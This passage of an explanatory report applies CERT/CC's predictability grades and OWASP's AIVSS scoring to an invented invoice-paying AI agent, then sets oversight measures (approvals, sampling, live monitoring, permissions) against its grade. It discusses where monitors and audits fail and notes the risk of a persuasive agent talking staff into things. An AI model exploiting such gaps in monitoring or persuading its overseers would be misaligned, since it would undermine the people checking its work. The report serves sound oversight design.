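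The company with the payments agent set a limit of one error in ten runs, which fills a gap in the definition of Bounded. But its definition of Transparent adds a test of faithfulness that isn't in the draft, so an agent could be Transparent by the draft's definition and Fragmented by the company's. The company should give its version of the input a different name and publish the definition with the grade.

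CERT/CC also suggests checking the size of a table, because analysts may be collecting information they don't use if each outcome covers more than 15 combinations on average. The average here is 27, but none of the four inputs is an obvious one to remove, because they all affect the grade equally.

### How firm the payments agent's grade is

Some of the payments agent's levels were close calls. Its Bounded level rests on a single duplicate invoice, and an assessor who looked at the model alone might have chosen Persuasive. The assessor can look up what would happen if these or other levels changed:

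| Situation | Row | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| As assessed | 40 | Uncertain |
| More tests show High-Variance behaviour | 67 | Uncertain |
| The assessor chooses Persuasive | 41 | Uncertain |
| Both of these | 68 | Opaque |
| The company can see only invoices and payments | 49 | Uncertain |
| The company also can't verify the payment limit | 52 | Opaque |
| The agent becomes Deterministic, Provable and Plain | 9 | Verifiable |

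No single change affects the grade, but some events affect two inputs at once. Suppose the company moves to a version of the agent that the vendor runs on its own servers. If the company loses visibility into the steps between invoice and payment, the agent falls to row 49. If the vendor's service also pays suppliers directly, payments bypass the company's checker. Nobody at the company can then verify the 5,000-euro limit, and the agent falls to row 52.

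Raising the grade is harder, since at least three inputs would have to reach their best level. The company could use fixed rules to match and pay invoices, extend its proofs to all the critical properties, and replace free text with templates. But the language model would then do little except read the invoices, so the company would have earned the grade Verifiable mostly by replacing its agent with an ordinary program. That may be the right choice for payments, but it would remove most of what made the agent useful.

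### From the grade to a priority

The grade feeds into the Agentic Impact Level together with the agent's environment and its execution power, meaning how much it can do by itself. Under CERT/CC's table, the nine pairings of power and environment give these levels:

| Execution power | Environment | Verifiable | Uncertain | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Isolated | Copilot | Copilot | Specialist |
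| Constrained | Connected | Copilot | Specialist | Specialist |
| Constrained | Pervasive | Specialist | Specialist | Prime Mover |
| Capable | Isolated | Copilot | Specialist | Specialist |
| Capable | Connected | Specialist | Specialist | Specialist |
| Capable | Pervasive | Specialist | Specialist | Prime Mover |
| High Leverage | Isolated | Specialist | Specialist | Prime Mover |
| High Leverage | Connected | Specialist | Specialist | Prime Mover |
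| High Leverage | Pervasive | Prime Mover | Prime Mover | Prime Mover |

The grade doesn't change the level for a Capable agent in a Connected environment or a High Leverage agent in a Pervasive one. In each of the other seven pairings it changes the level once, and in five of those the change comes between Uncertain and Opaque. A company therefore usually gains more in this table by keeping an agent from becoming Opaque than by making it Verifiable.

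The payments agent is in a Connected environment and pays most invoices without anyone's approval. If the assessor rates its execution power High Leverage, it is a Specialist while its grade is Uncertain and becomes a Prime Mover if its grade falls to Opaque. An assessor who gives more weight to the approvals for large payments might rate its execution power Capable instead. The agent would then be a Specialist whatever its grade, so the four inputs would not affect the priority of its flaws.

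The name Prime Mover fits the payments agent badly. CERT/CC describes a Prime Mover as an agent with broad autonomy that can direct other systems, change its own logic and interact with critical infrastructure. The payments agent can't do any of this. If it moved from row 40 to row 52, its powers could stay the same while the company became less able to follow and check them. The level therefore indicates how cautiously to treat the agent's flaws, but doesn't reliably describe what the agent can do.

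Finally, the assessor combines the Agentic Impact Level with the possible damage and the state of attacks on a particular flaw. CERT/CC's priority table gives these results when an agent changes from Specialist to Prime Mover:

| Attacks on the flaw | Contained damage | Significant damage | Critical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Scheduled, no change | Scheduled to Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle to Immediate |
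| Working method public | Scheduled to Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle, no change | Out-of-Cycle to Immediate |
| Under way | Out-of-Cycle to Immediate | Immediate, no change | Immediate, no change |

An attacker who took over the payments agent could cause moderate financial losses, so the damage is Significant. If researchers found a flaw in its email reader before anyone had exploited it or published a method, staff would repair it on the normal schedule if the agent were a Specialist, and sooner if it were a Prime Mover. Once somebody published a working attack, the priority would be Out-of-Cycle in both cases. For this agent, the difference between Uncertain and Opaque matters only before a flaw becomes easy to exploit.

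### OWASP's score

OWASP's AIVSS v0.8 uses arithmetic instead of a table. An assessor rates ten characteristics of an agent at 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, non-determinism, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. The sum, called F below, goes into this formula with the flaw's ordinary severity score, C, from CVSS version 4.0:

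AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has published a method for exploiting it, and 0.5 if neither is known. M is 1 without effective safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones. The agent's characteristics make up part of the difference between the flaw's severity and 10.

Suppose a bug makes the payments agent's software lose some log entries. OWASP gives a similar flaw a C of 5.3. Under its definitions, the payments agent could get 1 for autonomy and for language control, and 0.5 for each of tools, context, non-determinism and opacity. It has no lasting memory, changing identity, partner agents or power to modify itself, so F is 4. With a published method and no safeguards, the calculation is:

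1. The gap to 10 is 10 − 5.3 = 4.7.
2. The agent's characteristics add 4.7 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.82.
3. The total is 5.3 + 1.82 = 7.12, which rounds to 7.1.

This is a High score, although the flaw alone would be Medium. If the company made the agent's decisions fully traceable, F would drop to 3.5 and the score to 6.9, which is Medium. With the same improvement, the payments agent's grade would still be Uncertain in CERT/CC's table. Partial progress lowers the score in OWASP's formula, but in CERT/CC's table good levels cannot offset bad ones beyond a fixed threshold.

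The formula has some odd effects of its own. Three of OWASP's examples have the same F of 6.5 and the same T, but very different increases:

| Flaw | CVSS score | AIVSS score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual manipulation of an assistant's goals | 2.1 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Missing logs | 5.3 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| A compromised software library | 9.3 | 9.7 | 0.4 |

A minor flaw in a powerful agent can therefore score nearly as high as a severe one. OWASP intends this, and recommends restricting the agent in such cases because repairing the flaw alone won't reduce the risk much. But strong safeguards can also bring a score below the CVSS score, which OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor". For the payments agent, they would lower the score from 7.1 to 4.8, half a point below the 5.3 for the flaw alone. OWASP describes the value of 0.67 as provisional.

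### Ordered levels are not quantities

The levels in both systems form ordinal scales, which rank the levels but don't measure the distances between them. For example, Bounded is better than High-Variance, but nobody has established that this gap equals the gap between Deterministic and Bounded.

OWASP warns that the step from 5 to 6 in its final scores doesn't represent the same increase in risk as the step from 9 to 10, so users shouldn't average scores across flaws. It advises treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical, but acting on a difference that crosses from one band to another. For the payments agent, acting on a change of band gives great weight to the gap between 6.9 and 7.1, which comes from half a point on one characteristic.

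The warning also applies to the formula. To add the ten ratings, OWASP has to assume that half a point for memory is worth as much as half a point for autonomy. The web tool *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* avoids this kind of sum by sorting flaws into groups.

In its SSVC guidance, CERT/CC also rejects subtracting or dividing ordinal levels. A decision table needs neither, because someone assigns an outcome to each combination of levels directly. But the rule behind this table still relies on comparing inputs, because it treats the worst level on one input as equal to the worst level on any other. The advantage of a table is that a company can change only the row it objects to, whereas a change to OWASP's formula would affect every agent's score.

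### Whether another assessor would agree

A grade is of little use if it depends on who happens to do the assessment. The simplest test is to have two people assess the same agents and count how often they agree. But if nearly all agents are Uncertain, the two will agree often even if neither has looked closely. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

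A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the assessors agree no more often than they would by chance. For ordered levels, the calculation penalises a two-level disagreement more than a one-level disagreement.

Suppose two assessors grade ten agents and agree on eight. The observed disagreement is 0.2 in both of these cases:

| Grades given (20 in total) | Chance that two random grades differ | Alpha |
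|---|---|---|
| 12 Uncertain, 8 Opaque | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 18 Uncertain, 2 Opaque | 0.19 | −0.06 |

The second result is very poor even though the two people agreed 80 percent of the time, because they agreed only on agents that both called Uncertain and never on which agents were Opaque. A low alpha can therefore reflect a real weakness, but it can also occur because almost everything in the sample is alike, so it helps to report the plain rate of agreement as well.

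The draft doesn't include any figures on agreement. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tested a different system, which grades one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. Three language models rate 40 capabilities, such as whether consequential actions wait for approval, and fixed rules turn the ratings into a grade. The researchers applied the system to 30 public agents, using only the agents' code and documentation.

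When a new panel of models judged the same material, 27 of the 30 agents got the same number of stripes, and alpha for the individual ratings was 0.887. In another comparison, the panels differed and most of the agents' files came from a different selection. Alpha was still 0.812, but only 11 of 22 agents kept their number of stripes, which was no better than chance.

These results can both be true because alpha leaves out every capability that one panel couldn't rate. A panel that hadn't seen the file with an agent's step limit, for example, couldn't say whether the agent's runs were bounded. That missing rating didn't count as a disagreement, but it could lower the number of stripes. An organisation that wants comparable grades should therefore specify which evidence every assessor receives, as well as how to rate it.

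Agreement also varied between capabilities. For 10 of the 40, alpha was below 0.667, the lowest value Krippendorff accepts for tentative conclusions. It was 0.22 for whether an agent reports its failures and 0.37 for whether it keeps untrusted text separate from instructions. Both capabilities matter for the payments agent. Alpha was 0.50 for whether other people could run the agent, but 74 of the 80 ratings were identical and no rating was low enough to affect a grade.

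The study is weak evidence about human assessors. All the judges were models from one family, so their judgements may agree because the models make the same mistakes. Naik and colleagues did not compare any of the ratings with a person's, and they revised the rules after seeing the first results.

AgentStripes gives a range when missing evidence could change the result. Doing the same would still improve CERT/CC's table, which has no level for "could not assess". If the assessor of the payments agent couldn't establish its Verification Capability, the possible rows would be 37, 40 and 43. All three are Uncertain, so the missing evidence wouldn't change the grade. If the agent's internal process were also hidden, the possible rows would be 46, 49 and 52, and the grade should be given as "Uncertain or Opaque".

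### Agreement on levels and on grades

A decision table can hide disagreement between assessors. Suppose the payments agent belongs at the middle level on all four inputs, and an assessor gets each level right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low. The assessor has only a 41 percent chance of getting all four levels right (0.8 to the fourth power), but about a 94 percent chance of choosing the right grade, because one wrong level never changes the grade.

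The result is very different for an agent that really is Deterministic, Transparent, Provable and Fluent. Its correct grade is Verifiable, but one input is at the middle level. An assessor with the same 80 percent accuracy, whose errors are always one level, has only about a 50 percent chance of giving it that grade. A company should therefore get a second assessment before relying on a Verifiable grade. If two assessors both grade an agent Uncertain, the company should also compare the levels they gave each input, since they may disagree about most of them.

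### Who supplied the evidence

Two assessors can also reach the same wrong grade because they rely on the same biased evidence. A vendor might claim in a brochure that an agent's logs are complete, and both assessors might choose Transparent without opening a log. CERT/CC's table has no place to record whether a level is based on a brochure or a test.

AgentStripes records the evidence for each rating separately, on a scale from documentation up to tests by someone independent of both the developer and the assessor. An agent can get more than two stripes only if its safety behaviours have been shown in actual runs. But the model also multiplies each rating by a credit for the evidence, and the combined score can hide how strong that evidence is. A strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation earns 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one visible in the code, at 2/3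 × 0.70 = 0.47. Naik and colleagues therefore report the ratings and the evidence beside the combined score.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading the independence of the audit itself. They rate three things from 0 to 3:

- Who controls the auditor. Self-review gets 0, another team under the same management 1, an outside firm paid by the audited company 2, and an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays 3.
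- What technology the auditor shares with the agent. An auditor that uses the agent's own model may miss the same faults. A person who repeats a check by hand shares none of the agent's components and gets 3 for that check.
- Who could have falsified the evidence. The agent's own account gets 0 and logs under the provider's control get 1. Records that nobody can alter unnoticed after storage get 2, and records protected against fabrication even before storage get 3.

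The audit's grade is the lowest of its three ratings. An independent auditor can't make up for records that the vendor was free to edit.

Suppose the payments agent's assessor works in another department of the company, so the audit gets 1 for control. The hash chain and the outside auditor bring the logs close to 2 for evidence. If the assessor checks the traces by hand, the audit gets 1 overall. If the assessor has a second copy of the agent's model read them instead, the rating for shared technology falls to 0, and so does the overall grade. Either way, the summaries of the agent's reasoning get only 1 for evidence, because the provider produces them.

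Using more copies of the model doesn't help much. If n reviewers tend to miss the same faults, with a correlation of ρ between their misses, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. By the same formula, the three judges in AgentStripes would be worth 1.5 if their correlation were 0.5, though nobody has measured it.

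Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a real audit team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would find 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. The argument for independent evidence is convincing without this figure, which depends on values they chose rather than measured. These include a 60 percent chance that the internal team reports what it finds and the assumption that 90 percent of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first agent.

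A genuine record can still mislead if it is incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider of verification software that had to exclude 82 web addresses from its own records because it might have read them only in part. In 74 cases, the reading had stopped at 8,388,608 bytes, the software's limit. The software could still sign and protect a record that covered only the beginning of a page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation was complete, what it was drawn from and what it left out.

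For the payments agent, the record should state that the assessor took the sample of 40 payments from the bank statement, which months the statement covered, and whether the assessor left out any accounts. If the company pays suppliers from a second account that the assessor never saw, the 40 matching traces are no evidence about that account.

### When to assess again

Naik and colleagues are stricter than CERT/CC about when to repeat an assessment. Their results apply only to the version assessed, and even a minor release counts as a new version. Ratings based on test runs also lapse if the model behind the agent changes, and assessors must repeat any assessment older than twelve months before anyone reuses it.

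A company can save work by repeating only the parts that a change affects. For the payments agent, these might be:

| Change | What to assess again |
|---|---|
| The provider updates or replaces the model | All four inputs, though the proof about the checker still holds |
| The provider stops returning summaries | Opacity and Reflexivity |
| The agent gets a new tool or login | Non-Determinism, Verification Capability and execution power |
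| The agent starts to save notes between runs | Non-Determinism, Opacity and Reflexivity, and the environment |
| The agent may now answer clerks' objections | Deceptiveness Potential |
| The limit for unapproved payments rises to 20,000 euros | Verification Capability, execution power and possible damage |
| Many suppliers switch to a new invoice format | Non-Determinism |
| CERT/CC revises its definitions or table | The levels concerned, then the row |

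The company should also set a fixed date for the next assessment, because it doesn't control all of these changes.

The new levels should be compared with the old ones even when the grade is the same. If the payments agent lost its visible steps in March, its grade would still be Uncertain, and a manager who looked only at the grade would see no change. But the agent would have moved from row 40 to row 49, where one more input at its worst level would change the grade to Opaque.

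## Deciding how much oversight a grade calls for

The payments agent's grade is Uncertain, and the finance director wants to know how closely her staff should watch it. She can't find that in CERT/CC's tables, which rank how urgently an organisation should fix a flaw. An agent that makes costly mistakes but has no reported flaw gets no priority in them.

CERT/CC defines a Copilot, the lowest Agentic Impact Level, as an agent with heavily constrained actions "requiring human oversight", but doesn't mention oversight in defining the two higher levels. Reading these definitions as instructions could mislead her into supervising the weakest agents most. CERT/CC also cautions that no single decision point represents risk by itself. The company therefore needs a separate argument for how much oversight each grade calls for.

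### From opacity to oversight

The usual argument goes like this:

1. People can stop harm only if they notice it.
2. The more opaque an agent is, the less likely people are to notice the harm it causes.
3. So if two agents have the same powers, the more opaque one will cause more harm that nobody stops.
4. A company shouldn't accept extra harm just because it can't see it. It should therefore supervise the more opaque agent more closely or give it less authority.

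The argument is broadly right, but each step needs a qualification. People need to notice only the harm that fixed limits don't prevent, such as a payment of 1,840 euros to the wrong supplier. The payments agent's checker already refuses an unapproved payment of 7,200 euros, even when nobody in the finance department is at work.

A clerk can also find some of an opaque agent's mistakes by comparing a payment with its order. Opacity does more harm when no record shows which action was right, as when two orders match the same invoice. It is therefore a reason to watch those actions more closely, but not necessarily everything the agent does.

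The third step assumes that both agents make the same number of errors. Suppose a transparent agent makes 40 errors in 10,000 payments and staff catch 80 percent of them, while an opaque agent makes 10 and staff catch 20 percent. Each leaves eight errors uncorrected. An opaque agent can be as safe as a transparent one if it is accurate enough, but the company will find it harder to confirm that it is.

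### Three objections

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people hold automated decisions to a higher standard of transparency than human ones. A clerk can't describe what happened in her brain when she chose order 4417, and she may have thought of her stated reasons only afterwards. If the company trusts her anyway, it seems unfair to demand more from the agent.

Companies set spending limits for clerks, require second signatures and audit the books, largely because they can't see into anyone's head. Treating an AI agent like a clerk would mean similar controls, and some differences between them justify stricter ones. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide to authorising agents, notes that they have no clear legal status, moral responsibility or reputation to protect. Clerks are also unlikely to all start making the same mistake at once,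 but the guide warns that many agents in one organisation may run on the same model, so a single weakness can affect all of them simultaneously.

Another objection is that a good record can justify relying on something nobody understands. The philosopher Alex John London argued this about medical AI in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to do so because they had evidence that it worked. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued similarly in 2018 that people can be justified in trusting an opaque computer simulation if the process behind it is reliable. For them, evidence of reliability includes tests of the software, comparisons with the real world and a history of successes and failures.

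This is the strongest of the objections, and the company should accept much of it. A record of 3,000 different invoices handled without an error is better evidence than a plausible explanation of any one of them. However, the record no longer applies when the model or the kind of invoice changes, and it is accurate only if somebody notices the failures. A patient with a headache can tell whether the aspirin worked, but nobody may notice that the agent paid the wrong one of two similar orders. If staff catch only 20 percent of errors, a record of 2 errors in 1,000 payments suggests that there were about 10. London's argument therefore works best when people can check results without understanding the process.

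The last objection is that opaque agents are riskier, but more supervision will not help. A clerk who can see only the agent's own note has little to review, and people often accept wrong answers from an AI. The World Economic Forum calls a version of this problem the supervision paradox. An agent's work can become too complex for people to evaluate, and the agent may act faster than people can review its actions. Asking three clerks instead of one to read the same unsupported note would cost more and achieve little.

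This is a good reason to reduce the agent's authority, the second option in the argument's conclusion. It doesn't rule out review, since a clerk can still check a payment against an order. Before adding a reviewer, the company should establish what the reviewer will compare the agent's actions with. If there is nothing, it should restrict the agent instead.

### Choosing among the measures

A company has six main options, and they fail in different circumstances:

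| Measure | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Serious actions are rare and the approver can see the records | There are hundreds of requests, or the approver sees only the agent's note |
| Sampling afterwards | Errors are small, frequent and recoverable | A single error does serious damage |
| Live monitoring | Trouble shows up as a pattern, such as ten payments to one new account | The agent finishes before anyone responds |
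| Narrower permissions | Somebody can state the harm in advance as a rule | Avoiding the harm takes judgement |
| Reversibility | Somebody checks while there is still time to undo the action | Nobody looks, or the effect can't be undone |
| Refusal to deploy | Possible damage is critical and nobody can check the agent | The existing process is even less safe |

Requiring a person to approve every action quickly takes up a lot of staff time. If the payments agent handles 100 invoices a day and each approval takes three minutes, a clerk will spend five hours a day approving payments. She will also get used to clicking yes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. It recommends that organisations require approval at significant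 points, such as irreversible actions or unusual behaviour, and that approval requests be short and clear rather than long logs.

A delay can make an action reversible. The company could hold all the agent's payments at the bank until the next morning, so that staff could cancel a bad one. The wait hardly matters when invoices are due in 30 days. The delay only helps if somebody checks the payments in the meantime, which is why it works well with monitoring.

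One way to match the measures to the agent's grade and the possible damage, using CERT/CC's three damage levels, would be:

| Grade | Contained damage | Significant damage | Critical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | A small random sample | Sampling, with approval for large irreversible actions | Approval for every irreversible action, and live monitoring |
| Uncertain | Sampling that favours unusual cases | Narrow permissions, approval for large or unusual actions, and sampling | The agent proposes and a person acts |
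| Opaque | Narrow permissions and reversible actions only | The agent proposes, and a person acts after checking the records | Refusal to deploy |

The table is a starting point, and the company should adjust it according to the four input levels behind the grade. An erratic, unverifiable agent needs tight limits. But another agent may be graded Opaque only because it is persuasive and its reasoning is hidden. Its limits already work, and the danger is that it will talk people into things, so fixed templates would help more than a lower spending limit.

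Before refusing to deploy an agent, a company should also compare it with the alternative. If clerks currently pay 3 percent of invoices wrongly and an Opaque agent would pay 1 percent wrongly, rejecting the agent means accepting more errors. The average error rate matters less when the damage could be critical, because one mistake could bankrupt the company before it benefits from the lower rate.

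### How much an audit finds

Sampling is cheap, but its value depends heavily on whether the auditor can recognise a fault. Suppose the company audits 5 percent of payments at random, and an auditor who looks at a faulty payment detects the fault 80 percent of the time. If there are 20 faulty payments, the chance of finding at least one is:

1. The chance of catching any particular faulty payment is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04.
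2. The chance of missing it is 0.96.
3. The chance of missing all 20 is 0.96 to the twentieth power, or 0.44.
4. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56.

If the auditor detects only 20 percent of the faults, the chance of catching any particular one falls to 0.01 and the final result to 0.18. This is how opacity weakens an audit even though the number of audits stays the same:

| Faults detected when audited | Chance of finding at least 1 of 20 | Average number of faulty payments up to the first one found | Share of payments to audit for a 95% chance |
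|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.56 | 25 | 17% |
| 40% | 0.33 | 50 | 35% |
| 20% | 0.18 | 100 | 70% |

In the invented test with planted errors, clerks caught 80 percent of the errors when they could see the records and 20 percent when they had only the agent's notes. If each faulty payment is 1,840 euros, the company will on average have paid out 46,000 euros in faulty payments by the time it finds the first one with the records, and 184,000 euros with only the notes. Showing auditors the records is probably much cheaper than auditing four times as many payments.

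These figures hold only if the auditor's misses are independent. Suppose instead that all 20 faults have the same cause, and the auditor either recognises that kind of fault every time or never does. The company will then find a fault only if the sample includes a faulty payment, which has a probability of 0.64, and the auditor can recognise it. The chance falls from 0.56 to 0.51 at the higher detection rate and from 0.18 to 0.13 at the lower one. If the auditor can't recognise the fault, auditing more payments wouldn't help, but adding a second auditor with a different method might.

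The company can also choose its sample better. Suppose it makes 1,000 payments, and all 20 faults are among the 100 payments whose invoices didn't match exactly one order. If the auditor uses a 5 percent sample to check 50 of those 100 instead of 50 payments at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is about 0.88, even at the 20 percent detection rate. But the company would never learn about any faults in the other 900 payments, so it should keep some of the sample random.

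Sampling does little to protect against a single disastrous error. If the company uses the better auditor to check a 5 percent sample, it has a 4 percent chance of finding the error, and would find it only after the money had gone.

### When alerts exceed the staff's time

Live monitoring software can examine every payment instead of a sample, but somebody has to deal with the alerts. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) uses an economic model of a regulator and a firm to show that a partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterring violations. When the people reviewing alerts have limited time, the monitor's false alarm rate matters as much as how much it detects.

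Suppose 10 of the payments agent's 1,000 payments are wrong and the staff have time to check 50 alerts:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments flagged | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Correct payments flagged | 4%, or about 40 | 15%, or about 149 |
| Total alerts | 47 | 159 |
| Alerts that staff can check | 47 | 50 |
| Wrong payments that staff find | 7 | About 3 |

Monitor B detects more but leads to worse results, because the staff can check fewer than a third of its alerts. A vendor's claim that its monitor catches everything is therefore of little use without the false alarm rate. The company could also rank alerts by the amount at risk, so that the ones left unread involve the smallest amounts.

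The model's account of deterrence applies less directly here, because the threat of a fine doesn't deter the payments agent. But a dishonest supplier may watch which invoices get through and adjust the next ones. In the model of Jin and colleagues, the regulator needs more monitoring to deter a firm that can use AI to adapt more cheaply. If fraudsters can use AI to produce new invoices cheaply, the company may need more monitoring too.

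### How published frameworks use predictability

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), an earlier paper in the same series as the 2026 guide, links predictability to oversight most directly. It classifies agents by seven characteristics, including predictability, autonomy and authority (what the agent has permission to do). In high-risk or less predictable settings, it recommends that the agent only prepare actions and a person approve each one. In more stable settings, the agent can act within set limits while people monitor it and step in when necessary.

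The paper's measure of predictability is cruder than CERT/CC's because it only distinguishes deterministic from non-deterministic agents. That distinction is also loose, since one example, a robot vacuum cleaner, counts as deterministic even though it may take routes nobody specified. A company could quickly classify the payments agent as non-deterministic, but so are nearly all agents built on language models, so the label wouldn't help the company choose between them.

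The 2026 guide puts more weight on authority. It proposes a written profile for each use of an agent. The profile lists the agent's actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited, and names a checkpoint and an approver for each action with serious consequences. Predictability is used as evidence and has no section of its own among the profile's seven. The agent has to perform repeatably in tests before release and meet set criteria before it gets more authority. For the payments agent, raising the limit from 5,000 to 8,000 euros would require new test results and a new signature.

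The guide is also more sceptical about human supervision. It recommends rotating the people who approve actions and regularly testing them on cases with known answers. No critical limit should depend on AI oversight alone, so a second model should not be the only safeguard enforcing the payments agent's 5,000-euro limit.

IMDA treats unpredictability as one factor that makes errors more likely. It asks organisations to infer unpredictability from how much freedom the agent has and how complex its task is, rather than measure it directly. The damage an error does depends on other factors, such as whether the action is reversible. IMDA also describes four degrees of human involvement, from a person who approves every step to one who only audits the agent's actions afterwards.

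Its advice on payments is not entirely consistent. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that might require approval, but one of the four arrangements requires approval only above a predefined amount, as the company does with its 5,000-euro limit. Setting a threshold is more practical, because a small payment to a regular supplier is usually recoverable. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the agency updated the framework on 20 May with case studies and further guidance, including on automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too much.

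Unlike these voluntary frameworks, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is law, but it covers only high-risk systems and won't apply before December 2027. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match each system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, spot unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop it.

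| Framework | Role of predictability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | One of seven characteristics | Less predictable settings call for approval before action |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Part of the evidence from tests | More authority only after the agent meets set criteria |
| IMDA, 2026 | Makes errors more likely | Limits on the agent, and approval at significant points |
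| Article 14 | Not a separate criterion | People must be able to notice unexpected behaviour and intervene |

None of the four frameworks sets a numerical threshold, so two companies could follow the same one and supervise identical agents very differently. Under all four, supervision should depend on what an agent can do as well as on how it behaves. Article 14 doesn't require a full explanation of every decision, but the provider of an Opaque agent would have trouble showing that people can interpret its output or spot its failures.

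### What people do when they supervise agents

People may not supervise an agent in the way its designers expect. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

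Anthropic interprets the figures as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, and suggests counting approvals is a poor way to measure oversight. However, the figures don't measure whether the interruptions came in time or how many errors people missed. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if the users were no more attentive.

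Programmers can also catch and undo mistakes more easily than most workers, because they can run automatic tests on the agent's code and restore an earlier version if something breaks. The finance staff can't restore yesterday's bank balance, so the company shouldn't assume that its clerks can safely relax their approvals as they get used to the agent. It should measure how many planted errors the clerks still catch after six months.

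### The payments agent under two grades

While its grade is Uncertain and the possible damage Significant, the payments agent can keep its power to pay. The company could adopt these rules:

- The agent pays up to 5,000 euros, through the checker and only into accounts in the supplier file.
- A clerk approves every larger payment and every change of account. She uses her own login, not the shared one, and sees the records beside the request.
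- All payments wait at the bank until the next morning.
- An auditor checks half of the invoices that don't match exactly one order, and 5 percent of the rest, before the bank releases the money.
- Every month, the assessor plants errors to measure how many the clerk and the auditor catch.

If 10 of the day's 100 invoices are unusual, the company would do about 10 audits. At ten minutes each, they would take a little over an hour and a half, compared with five hours for approving every payment. Some small errors will get through, but the company can usually recover the money from regular suppliers.

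If the company moves to the vendor-run version of the agent, which hides its steps and bypasses the checker, the grade falls to Opaque. The company should then take away the agent's power to pay rather than add audits, because the auditor would have less to look at and nothing would enforce the 5,000-euro limit. The agent can still read invoices and propose payments, but a clerk compares each proposal with the order and makes the payment herself. That brings back the five hours of work a day, which may be more than the agent saves.

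An easier solution is to have the bank enforce the rules, if it can. Suppose it rejects any payment above 5,000 euros without a second signature and any payment to an account the company hasn't registered. The company can then verify its most important limits again, and the grade returns to Uncertain even though the agent's process is still hidden. The agent could go back to paying invoices that match exactly one order.

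The company shouldn't simply go back to the old rules, though, because the agent would be in row 49 of CERT/CC's table instead of row 40, and its auditors would have less evidence. If the monthly test showed that they caught 40 percent of planted errors instead of 80, they would have to audit about twice as many payments to have the same chance of finding a fault. Clerks should also handle every invoice that matches two orders, because nobody could reconstruct why the agent chose one order over the other. If the vendor won't accept the bank's limits and the company can't spare a clerk for five hours a day, it shouldn't use this version of the agent.
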